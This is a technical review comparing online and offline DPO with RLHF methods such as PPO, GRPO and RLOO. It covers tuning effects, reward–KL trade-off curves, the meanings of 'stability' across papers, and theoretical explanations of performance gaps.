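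Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, as DPO's does. The other four are pointwise, meaning they raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one separately. The TL;DR figures are a 3B Llama policy's win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, and the Arena-Hard figures are for an 8B Llama policy.

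| Loss | Type | TL;DR | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summaries, seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of each other. On Arena-Hard, every pairwise loss scores higher than every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 70, since there are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. Within each type, most of the differences are about the size of the confidence intervals, which extend roughly two points either way.

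The effect of tuning was far larger than the differences between tuned losses. ASFT and ORPO originally had no $\beta$. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on summaries rose by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87%, and ORPO's rose by 7.0 points. Without tuning, ASFT would have looked like a failure on this task, but with tuning it was only a few points behind the other losses.

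Gorbatovski et al. warn that their conclusions may not carry over to online DPO. But the losses commonly used for online preference learning (DPO, IPO and SLiC) are all pairwise, so the experiment gives little reason to expect large differences between them once each has suitable settings. The trial by He et al. tried only one setting for each loss.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of tuning, though not in language models. The researchers trained 162,864 policies offline, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets from simulated robotics, navigation and Atari games. They typically tried up to 200 combinations of settings for each algorithm and dataset, then compared how much results varied across settings with how much they varied across random seeds.

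Scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across random seeds in 92% of cases. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Repeating a run with new seeds is therefore a poor substitute for tuning, because it measures only the smaller source of variation. A paper can report tight error bars over three seeds for a baseline that would have scored ten points higher with a different $\beta$.

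Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. After that many trials, most algorithms had come close to their best score, although the ranking of algorithms on robotics and navigation tasks took longer to settle. The choice of test tasks also affected the ranking. When they drew 10 to 15 of the 57 robotics and navigation datasets at random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first about 20% to 25% of the time. Papers on preference learning often use only two or three chat benchmarks.

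These figures may not apply to language models. The control policies learn from scratch, which could make them more sensitive to settings, whereas preference training starts from a capable model and usually makes fairly small changes to it. But ASFT's 43-point gain and PPO's reversal on APPS show that language models can be very sensitive too. The recommended number of trials is also hard to run when each one means training a large model.

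### Choosing the pairs, and what a higher win rate can hide

In online DPO, the policy can write more answers than anyone labels, so researchers have to choose which pairs to use. *Active* selection picks the pairs expected to be most informative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random choice while keeping the prompts, starting model and number of labels the same. The active method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

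They trained models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with three seeds per condition. They used several annotators, from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to GPT-5, and the same annotator judged the results. They also measured each policy's accuracy on standard ability tests. The table gives some results on harmlessness prompts. Win rates are against the supervised fine-tuned model, and changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

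| Policy | Annotator and judge | Random, win rate | Random, accuracy | Active, win rate | Active, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | +0.5 | 66.4 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork (strong) | 60.9 | +1.2 | 61.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeBERTa (weak) | 97.9 | −5.3 | 96.7 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeBERTa (weak) | 73.7 | −11.5 | 96.5 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2B | Beaver (safety) | 54.9 | −9.6 | 75.9 | +0.1 |

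Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random sampling, and with GPT-5-mini it was clearly worse. It also took 20 times as long per cycle of labelling and training. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the policy's own answers are already relevant, so a random sample of them is hard to improve on. But Oh and colleagues tested only one active method. Selection worked much better in Asghari and colleagues' simulation, which chose pairs by the uncertainty of an updated reward model.

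The accuracy columns matter more for comparing alignment methods. With DeBERTa as the annotator, Qwen3-1.7B won 97.9% of its comparisons but became 5.3 points less accurate. In an extreme case, a Gemma-2B policy gradually stopped answering. Its answers averaged 206 characters at first, but after 500 steps all 16 sampled answers were empty. Its win rate under Beaver was still above 70%, since an empty answer is harmless.

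The largest average losses come from occasional collapses. For Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa, the average loss is 11.5 points with a standard deviation of 16, which is consistent with one of the three runs losing about 30 points and the other two only about 2 each. Active selection seems to have prevented some collapses on harmlessness prompts, but on the UltraFeedback dataset, both ways of choosing pairs led to losses of around nine points with similarly wide spreads.

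A model can reach a high win rate without losing accuracy. With DeBERTa as the annotator on helpfulness prompts, Llama-3.2-3B won 96% of its comparisons under random selection and gained 2.2 points in accuracy. The results depend largely on the annotator and the task, and sometimes on the seed.

The Meta experiments are a clearer case and used a stronger reward model. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, but its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together raised both scores, to 65.6% on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500. These results are a reason not to judge online DPO by win rates alone. They don't show that RLHF would preserve abilities better, because the Meta researchers did not run GRPO under these conditions and Oh and colleagues had no reinforcement-learning baseline.

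### What developers' own recipes can show

Large AI companies have more money to test methods than academic researchers do, but they have not all settled on one family, so their choices are limited evidence about which works better. DeepSeek used GRPO at scale for R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on both checkable and open-ended tasks, as the Meta researchers note. The chat models that Nie and colleagues described at Meta in 2026 went through both DPO and reinforcement learning.

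A published training recipe shows that a method worked well enough to use, but rarely how well another method would have done with the same data, labels and tuning.

Developers also choose methods for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the resulting model. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO, so it already had the software and experience to use it. For mathematics and programming, a checker scores each answer directly, and GRPO can use that score without preference pairs. GRPO also usually trains on more answers per prompt than online DPO, so a company with less memory per machine might choose online DPO even if both methods would produce equally good models.

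## Reward against drift, and training stability

Most of the comparisons so far give each method a single final score. But every method trades reward against drift from the reference model, and $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training determine how far the policy drifts. One method can therefore outscore another because it learned more from the feedback or only because it drifted further. The score doesn't measure the harm from the extra drift, such as lost abilities and a higher risk of reward hacking.

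### How to read a reward–KL curve

The two replies to the professor show the trade-off on a small scale. Suppose the reference model gives each reply a probability of 50%, and the apology's reward is 0.8 higher. The exact solution of the shared objective then gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Probability of the apology | Gain in average reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
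| 0.5 | 83% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Plotted as reward against KL, these points lie on a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. It ends at a gain of 0.4 and a KL of 0.69, where the policy always apologises. No policy can lie above this curve. Suppose method A ends with a gain of 0.30 at a KL of 0.60, and method B with a gain of 0.26 at a KL of 0.24. A has the higher score, but B's gain is close to the maximum possible at its KL. With a smaller $\beta$, B might well have overtaken A.

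For real models, researchers draw the curve by training several policies with different values of $\beta$ and evaluating them at intervals. A method whose curve lies above another's earns more reward for the same drift. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much drift the developer will accept.

Rafailov and colleagues plotted true reward against KL for a task that rewards text with a particular sentiment. They trained 22 policies and measured both quantities every 100 steps. Offline DPO's curve lay above PPO's throughout, but they tried only four target KL values for PPO and four values of $\beta$ for DPO. They also did not vary the batch size or normalise advantages in this sweep. Changes of this kind later improved PPO's poor results on programming problems.

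*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the curve of reward against drift as its main measure, and reports a higher curve for further rounds of DPO on new answers than for offline DPO. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with a related reinforcement-learning method on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, and attributes most of the differences between their curves to noise.

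### Measuring from different reference models

Two methods can be compared on a plot of reward against KL only if KL is measured from the same model for both. If the reference model is updated to the latest policy after each round, five full rounds on the two replies at a $\beta$ of 1 produce the same policy as a single round at 0.2, with a KL of 0.60 from the original model. But the final policy's KL from the previous round's policy is only 0.007. Plotting the policy at this smaller KL would put it far above the theoretical limit on reward at that KL.

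Some existing methods make this mistake easy. In Liu and colleagues' online DPO runs, the reference model moves along with the policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises its main GRPO baseline for moving away from the policy that generated the current answers, because its experiments train from scratch and have no separate reference model. Both choices are reasonable for training, but neither penalty measures the total drift. He and colleagues' plot of DAR against its baselines had a similar problem. Measuring every finished policy against the same frozen model avoids it.

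The KL units also have to match. Rafailov and colleagues add up the KL over all the tokens in an answer, but it is also possible to average it per token. A total of 10 over a 100-token answer is an average of 0.1. With totals, a policy that writes longer answers can appear to have drifted further even if its choice of each token has changed no more than another policy's.

### Online and offline training at equal KL

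Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared how well online and offline training perform for a given KL divergence. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters as the ground truth and relabelled four datasets with it: summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and Chatbot Arena conversations.

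The offline policies learned directly from the relabelled pairs. The online policies learned from their own answers, with labels from a 770-million-parameter preference model trained on the same pairs. Both groups used the IPO loss and policies of the same size. The true judge then compared each policy's answers with those of a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts.

As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. The online policies generally did better at equal KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning does not explain the online policies' advantage, because they used a single configuration, while the offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths.

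The online policies had no extra human or judge labels, since their annotator had learned from the same pairs as the offline policies. The result therefore conflicts with the NVIDIA simulation, in which online training lost its advantage once a learned reward model replaced the true judge. The results may differ because NVIDIA's offline pairs were unusually good, or because the reward models differed in quality.

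Tang and colleagues tested five explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the final online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Online training relies on a more accurate classifier | Compare policies' accuracy on labelled pairs with their win rates | Little correlation |
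| The loss contrasts two answers | Imitate the preferred answer and ignore the other | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The shuffling test is especially informative because it changed only the order of the pairs, which in their original order reproduce the online run. Shuffling removed most of the benefit, but a small amount did no harm, which fits the Meta finding that DPO can learn from slightly old answers. Coverage still matters in some conditions. When the policies only imitated preferred answers, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. It also recovered more of the gap with larger policies on two of three tasks.

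In theory, offline training should produce a policy at least somewhat better than the one that generated the data. In the test with better answers, the data came from a strong policy, but the trained policy was much weaker than that one. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data source gives some probability to every possible answer. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model, so the data was close to on-policy at first.

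They also found that a policy can classify answers well but write them badly. Any policy trained this way can rank two answers by their implicit rewards. The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked less than 50% correctly. The online policies still wrote better answers.

The reason seems to be that a policy can learn to rank a pair without becoming more likely to write the better answer. Offline training lowered the probability of the preferred answers in the dataset, and presumably lowered that of the rejected answers further. Online training compares answers the policy already tends to write, so each update changes its likely output more directly. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is therefore a poor substitute for judging the answers a policy writes.

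Tang and colleagues did not test PPO, partly because it has no natural offline version. Their curves are strong evidence for training on fresh answers, which online preference learning and RLHF both do, but they don't show which of the two performs better at the same KL divergence.

### How close the methods come to the limit

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how to estimate the best possible curve for a real model. They prove that the best policy's gain in average reward is

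$$\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

In the two-reply example with $\beta = 0.2$, the divergences are 0.60 and 1.32, which gives the gain of 0.39 in the table. To estimate the gain without training, the researchers sample answers from the starting model, score them, and weight each one by $e^{r/\beta}$. About 1,000 answers per prompt are enough for most of the curve.

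They compared this limit with four methods on two tasks. The safety task used Zephyr-7B and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the TL;DR summary task used Pythia-1B. One method, best-of-N, involves no training. The starting model generates N answers and the reward model picks the best. The table gives the largest reward gain from the best and worst settings tried, within the KL range for which they had calculated the limit.

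| Method | Safety, best | Safety, worst | Summaries, best | Summaries, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | – | 0.387 | – |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | – | 0.385 | – |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 1.886 | 0.282 | 0.175 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.918 | 0.214 | 0.011 |
| Offline DPO | 1.690 | 0.512 | 0.218 | 0.044 |

Best-of-N nearly reaches the limit, but at high KL it needs almost 10,000 answers per prompt, too many for practical use. GRPO achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain on both tasks. Offline DPO is at a disadvantage because it was trained on preference data, without the reward model that produced these scores. Online DPO could have used that reward model, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not include online DPO in their comparison.

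GRPO also has the narrowest range of results on safety, but the researchers varied its settings less. Its learning rates in those runs differed by a factor of 2.5, compared with 10 for DPO. On summaries, five GRPO runs with identical listed settings gained between 0.249 and 0.277, so a difference of two or three hundredths may be due to chance.

The researchers trained PPO and GRPO with five seeds and measured the area under each reward–KL curve. PPO averaged 5.0 on safety and 2.2 on summaries, compared with 4.1 and 1.7 for GRPO, and was ahead for every seed on both tasks. This reverses the order in the table above. The best gain depends only on the highest point of the curve, whereas the area depends on the whole curve and how much of the KL range it covers. The five seeds therefore show that PPO's lead is repeatable under one measure, but not that PPO is better in general.

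### When KL is the measure of stability

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses KL from the reference model as the "primary stability metric" for RLHF. Its method, rejection-gated policy optimisation (RGPO), replaces PPO's clip with a smooth function that reduces the influence of an answer whose probability has changed a lot since the policy generated it. RGPO also penalises drift from both the recent policy and the reference model.

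Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts with three seeds per method. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 400 iterations, with standard deviations.

| Method | Reward | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| RGPO | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |
| Offline DPO | – | 0.079 ± 0.020 |

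Sun and colleagues conclude that RGPO beats the other online methods on both reward and KL. The reward result is not convincing, because RGPO's lead over PPO is 0.032 and the standard error of that difference, with three runs each, is about 0.042. RGPO's KL is clearly lower than GRPO's, but Sun and colleagues ran GRPO without any penalty for drifting from the reference model. They also tested each method at only one penalty strength, which gives a single point per method instead of a curve of reward against KL. PPO with a stronger penalty might have reached the same KL as RGPO.

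*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies ways of dividing a reward among the parts of an answer, so that PPO can give more credit to the parts that earned it. ABC divides the reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, and SCAR according to each token's estimated contribution to the score. S2T-RLHF first divides the reward among sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence within fixed bounds.

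In one run at more than three times the usual learning rate, the training reward under ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while KL kept rising. ABC's KL became erratic after about 450 steps. S2T-RLHF avoided this collapse. Chen and colleagues suggest that token-level schemes amplify noise because the reward model scores whole answers and provides little reliable information about individual tokens. This explanation is plausible, but they present the run as an illustration, and one run at such a high learning rate doesn't show how often a collapse would happen.

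At the usual learning rate, they measured stability in four ways over three seeds. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, S2T-RLHF compared with ordinary PPO as follows:

| Measure (lower is better) | Ordinary PPO | S2T-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Step-to-step change in the training objective | 0.0111 | 0.0072 |
| Variation in entropy (the randomness of the policy's choices) | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| KL from the reference model | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
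| Variation in reward within a batch | 0.24 | 0.45 |

S2T-RLHF is better than ordinary PPO on two measures and worse on the other two. Chen and colleagues still call it more stable, because they regard its higher KL, which came with a higher reward, as useful learning. By Sun and colleagues' standard, ordinary PPO would be more stable.

The published spreads don't show how much the seeds differed. In the first 1,000 steps, the average change in S2T-RLHF's objective is 0.00101, with a standard deviation of 0.01299. Three non-negative averages, one per seed, with a mean of 0.00101 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.0018. The published figure must therefore include other variation, probably from step to step.

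### What papers mean by "stability"

Papers use the word for at least six things:

- Spread across seeds. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) trains each method with three seeds and reports the standard deviation of the final scores.
- Reward collapse. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), GRPO's reward falls from 0.567 to 0.199 within two steps.
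- KL growth, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment, where GRPO's KL rose from about 0.25 to 0.74.
- Changes in answer length. In *RPO* (2026), a paper unrelated to NVIDIA's RPO-bwd, the answers of a model trained with GRPO suddenly become much shorter after about 200 iterations.
- Sensitivity to settings. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), tripling one reward weight lowers PPO's accuracy on one measure from 72.6% to 50.8% but raises GRPO's from 74.0% to 77.7%.
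- Fluctuation from step to step, as in Chen and colleagues' measure of the training objective.

A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might reach the same poor score with every seed, or drift steadily towards reward hacking without a sudden change. In simulated robotics, Sun and colleagues found that TRPO, an older algorithm, kept the tightest control over each update and varied less across seeds than PPO, but scored lower on all four tasks.

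The length of a training run can also affect a comparison. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), GRPO and a variant called DAPO reach almost the same peak on e-commerce searches, 0.809 and 0.808. GRPO starts to decline after step 550 and has dropped sharply by step 1,200, while DAPO holds steady. Neither declines on email searches. A comparison that stopped at step 500, or kept only each method's best checkpoint, would have missed GRPO's decline on e-commerce searches.

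An algorithm's stability can depend on its version and settings, so a claim that GRPO is unstable needs to specify them. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without its KL penalty collapses on tasks with rare rewards, even though that penalty only limits drift from the recent policy.

### What a claim of "more stable than RLHF" needs

For a developer, the most useful meaning of "more stable" is usually that fewer training runs fail. To support that claim, researchers would have to define failure in advance, for example as the true reward falling below the starting model's level. They would also need to name the reinforcement-learning algorithm, since PPO, RLOO and GRPO fail in different conditions. Each method should have the same starting model, feedback and tuning budget, and training should continue well past the point where the true reward usually peaks. If the claim is about drift,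 researchers should measure every policy's KL divergence from the same frozen model, and if it is about sensitivity, they should count how many settings work within comparable ranges.

Researchers should also publish the result of every run, because an average can hide failures. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) trains a 3B model on a number puzzle with four seeds. Ordinary GRPO solves 7.7% of problems with two of the seeds and 43–47% with the other two. The average, 26.4%, is not close to the score of any run.

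Rare failures require many more runs. If one run in ten fails, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

| Runs | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 29 | 95% |

If a method fails in 10% of runs, researchers using the usual three seeds would miss the problem 73% of the time. Three successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, because even a method that fails 60% of the time would succeed in all three about 6% of the time.

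Comparing two methods takes even more runs. Suppose RLHF fails one time in ten and online DPO never fails. With 29 runs of each, RLHF would fail about three times on average, but three failures against none could easily be chance. It would take at least six failures against none to reach the usual 5% level on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. For an 80% chance of seeing that result, researchers would need about 78 runs of each method.

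Repeating training often enough to catch rare failures is practical for small models but not for large ones. Stressing each method, as Chen and colleagues did with higher learning rates, makes failures common, so fewer runs are needed. If half the runs fail, five runs have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. But the result applies to the stressed settings, and a method that survives them may not be the one that fails least often under normal settings.

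None of the direct comparisons between online preference learning and RLHF comes near these numbers. The DAR trial used three seeds and found no consistent difference in spread between the families. The NVIDIA researchers reported that several RLOO runs crashed while their own preference method did not. The crashes suggest that RLOO may fail more often in that set-up, but nobody has measured how often online DPO fails under the same conditions.

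## What theory predicts about the two families

Under ideal conditions, RLHF and direct preference learning produce the same policy. If an experiment finds a real difference between them, at least one of those conditions must not have held. Theorists have studied several ways this can happen, and each explains some experimental results better than others.

### When the two families should agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that standard RLHF and offline DPO reach the same policy if four conditions hold:

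- Both learn from the same preference data.
- Both use the Bradley–Terry model to turn preferences into rewards.
- The reward model can represent the same rewards as the policy can represent implicitly, and these include the best fit to the data.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

The two replies to the professor show why. If 69% of annotators prefer the apology, the reward model learns to score it 0.8 higher than the curt reply. With a $\beta$ of 1 and a reference model that gives each reply a probability of 50%, reinforcement learning then makes the apology 2.2 times as likely as the curt reply. DPO fits the same 69% directly by finding the policy whose implicit rewards differ by 0.8, which also makes the apology 2.2 times as likely.

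These conditions guarantee that both methods reach the same policy, but that policy may still be bad. If there is too little data, or the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences badly, both methods make the same mistake. If the model is correct and there is enough data on every answer, both find the best policy. Online DPO does too, because the best fit is then the same whichever pairs it trains on.

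Many comparisons break the first condition. Guo and colleagues trained their online DPO policy with live labels that their RLHF policy did not have, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the two to perform equally well. A difference is harder to explain when online training uses a reward model learned from the same fixed preferences as the offline policy, because that reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data does.

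Swamy and colleagues tested this case on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same preferences. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. Online and offline training both used the DPO loss with the same settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training still beat offline training by 10 to 12 points, whether they used all the preference data or only part of it.

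### Coverage

One possible explanation is that the training answers include too few good ones. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of 0.1% under the starting model. A sample of 100 pairs contains 200 answers, so it has a $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or 18%, chance of including the best one. Once the policy gives that answer a probability of 5%, the chance is above 99.9%. For a 95% chance of seeing the answer, researchers would need about 1,500 pairs from the starting model but only 30 from the improved policy.

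*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability under the source of the data. It proves that offline DPO needs a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, so the source must give every possible answer some minimum probability. RLHF needs the limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

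The reason is that RLHF computes its KL penalty on answers sampled from the current policy. Suppose the reference model writes gibberish 0.1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the two replies to the professor, and that the dataset contains no gibberish. The DPO loss depends only on how likely the two replies are relative to each other, so a policy that writes gibberish 90% of the time can have the same loss as one that never does. RLHF would sample the gibberish almost immediately. That policy's KL from the reference model is about 5.9, so with a $\beta$ of 1 the penalty subtracts about 5.9 from its average reward.

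Song and colleagues tested a partial remedy that adds to offline DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled answers. It outperformed plain DPO on both summaries and AlpacaEval. Swamy and colleagues point out that such a penalty doesn't fully close the gap with online methods.

Coverage would explain why, in the Humanline experiments, Gemma-2-27B learned much less from Llama's answers than from those of another Gemma model. But it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the offline policy in Tang and colleagues' shuffling test had the same coverage as an online run and still gained little.

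The theorem also doesn't show how online DPO compares with RLHF. Online DPO would sample the gibberish too, and a competent annotator would reject it. Song and colleagues leave methods with online labels to future work.

### How online DPO improves its own coverage

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse online DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes a batch of pairs, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. A better policy writes good answers more often, which makes the next batch more informative. Leaving out constants, the error after the next round is

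$$r_{k+1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}$$

where $r_k$ is the current distance from the best policy, $n$ is the batch size, and $C(r_k)$ measures how badly a policy at that distance can cover the best policy's answers.

In the worst case, $C(r)$ grows like $e^{2r}$. With $n = 100$ and a starting error of 3, the error falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. If all five batches came from the starting model instead, the final error would be about 0.9. But with $n = 40$, the first round would raise the error to 3.2, so online DPO needs a minimum batch size to improve.

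Kim and colleagues prove that, above that minimum, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, offline DPO needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $C$ is the starting model's coverage term. Online DPO needs roughly $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, whichever is larger, ignoring some further factors. Both methods still need a first batch drawn from the starting model.

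The proof relies on the strong assumptions that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the annotator reports them without bias, and that each round finds the exact optimum. It also requires that the policy adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features, and that some setting of those weights gives the best policy. A real network learns the features too. The full bound contains large constants, so a developer can't use it to work out how many pairs to collect.

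Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using a reward model as the annotator. Over three rounds of online DPO, Llama's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over its data. On TL;DR, with five runs per method, online DPO kept improving for five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving early and then declined.

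The theory fits the Meta finding that DPO learned as well from answers up to 100 steps old as from new ones, since the proof needs only occasional new batches. It also suggests why live labels made such a difference in Guo and colleagues' experiments. With a fixed reward model, the policy's answers improve during training but aren't used to update the reward model. Standard RLHF therefore gets only part of the benefit of online learning, although RLHF that keeps updating its reward model could get all of it.

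If coverage explains the gain, online training should help little when the starting model already writes excellent answers often. The shuffling result is a problem for this explanation, which predicts that pairs from late in an online run will be informative in any order.

Kim and colleagues also predict an advantage for methods that learn from the size of the reward gap, as RLOO does. A reward model's scores give this gap exactly, whereas a preference label drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry probability is a noisy measure of it. In theory, using the scores makes the error fall in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, down to a floor set by the reward model's mistakes. Their experiments show no clear sign of this advantage. After three rounds, a method that used the scores reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.0%, slightly below online DPO's 45.4%.

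### When one of the models is too weak

Shi and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the policy model can represent the best policy. Either model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters does so. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, so that only misspecification can cause a difference between the two families.

| What is too weak | RLHF against offline DPO | Online DPO |
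|---|---|---|
| Neither | Equal | Equal to both |
| The policy | RLHF is at least as good and sometimes better | Cannot always catch up with RLHF |
| The reward model | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better | Shares DPO's advantage |
| Both, with matching limits | Equal | Can beat both |
| Both, with one more limited than the other | Either can win | No general ranking |

When a policy can't be right about every answer, RLHF and DPO distribute the errors differently. RLHF chooses the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty, so errors on answers the policy will rarely write matter little. Offline DPO is trained to fit all the pairs in its data, including comparisons between two bad answers that the final policy would never produce. Online DPO comes closer to RLHF because it trains on pairs of answers that the policy currently writes. But Shi and colleagues construct a case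 in which online DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its update close to RLHF's objective.

If the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises the policy for the wrong reward. DPO avoids this problem by not using a reward model, but online DPO avoids it only if its labels come from the true annotator. If a weak reward model chooses the preferred responses, online DPO is trained on the same errors.

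That condition also matters in the case where online DPO beats both other methods. There, RLHF's reward model is a compromise fitted to the starting model's answers, and RLHF gets no new labels, while online DPO keeps refitting to the policy's current answers with new, correct labels. The result supports collecting feedback on new answers, which RLHF could also do by retraining its reward model.

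The NVIDIA simulation fits this reading, because RLOO and online RPO-bwd, a preference method, both fell behind offline DPO once they used a learned reward model.

Shi and colleagues also use their cases to explain older results, such as PPO's win over DPO on programming problems, where PPO had an exact reward. This explanation is less convincing because nobody measured whether the policy was too weak for those problems, and PPO won only after Xu and colleagues had improved its training recipe, which shouldn't matter under exact optimisation. A better test would give both methods an accurate reward and train policies of increasing size. If policy weakness is the right explanation, RLHF's lead should shrink as the policy gets stronger.

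In their small GPT-2 experiments, RLHF gained an advantage as they raised the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4, even when both models were strong enough. They had predicted this, because online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective well only when rewards are small or the policy already fits them well. So even if the two methods reach the same endpoint in theory, their results can still differ after a finite training run.

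With limited data, the two methods can perform differently even if the reward model and the policy are both strong enough. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token according to how well the answer is likely to turn out. That depends on the reward and on everything the reference model might write next, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

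Shi and colleagues prove this for a task with two-token answers, in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect part of the reward. A reward model trained to favour solutions with few features has an error of at most about $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ after $n$ comparisons, while DPO's error is at least about $d/n$. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.13 and 0.5, ignoring constants. Because $d/n$ falls faster, the bounds cross at about 29,000 comparisons and no longer show an advantage for the reward model beyond that point. The result is about small datasets, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't explicitly favour solutions with few features.

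### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea to explain their 10-to-12-point gap. In a maze, for example, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every junction. If the same is true of answers to prompts, a reward model can learn to judge them from fewer preferences than a policy needs to learn to write them. Online training then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches through all policies.

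Some of their evidence supports the premise. In summarization, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than did the implicit rewards of policies trained on the same data.

They then looked for tasks where the advantage should vanish. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the same order in the policy's summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO brought a small one, so there was still room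 to improve.

Both tests could have refuted the hypothesis and didn't, but the results also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so coverage is less of a problem. A reward model can't reliably learn ROUGE-L for new posts without seeing the human summaries, so online training may have failed because its reward model was poor.
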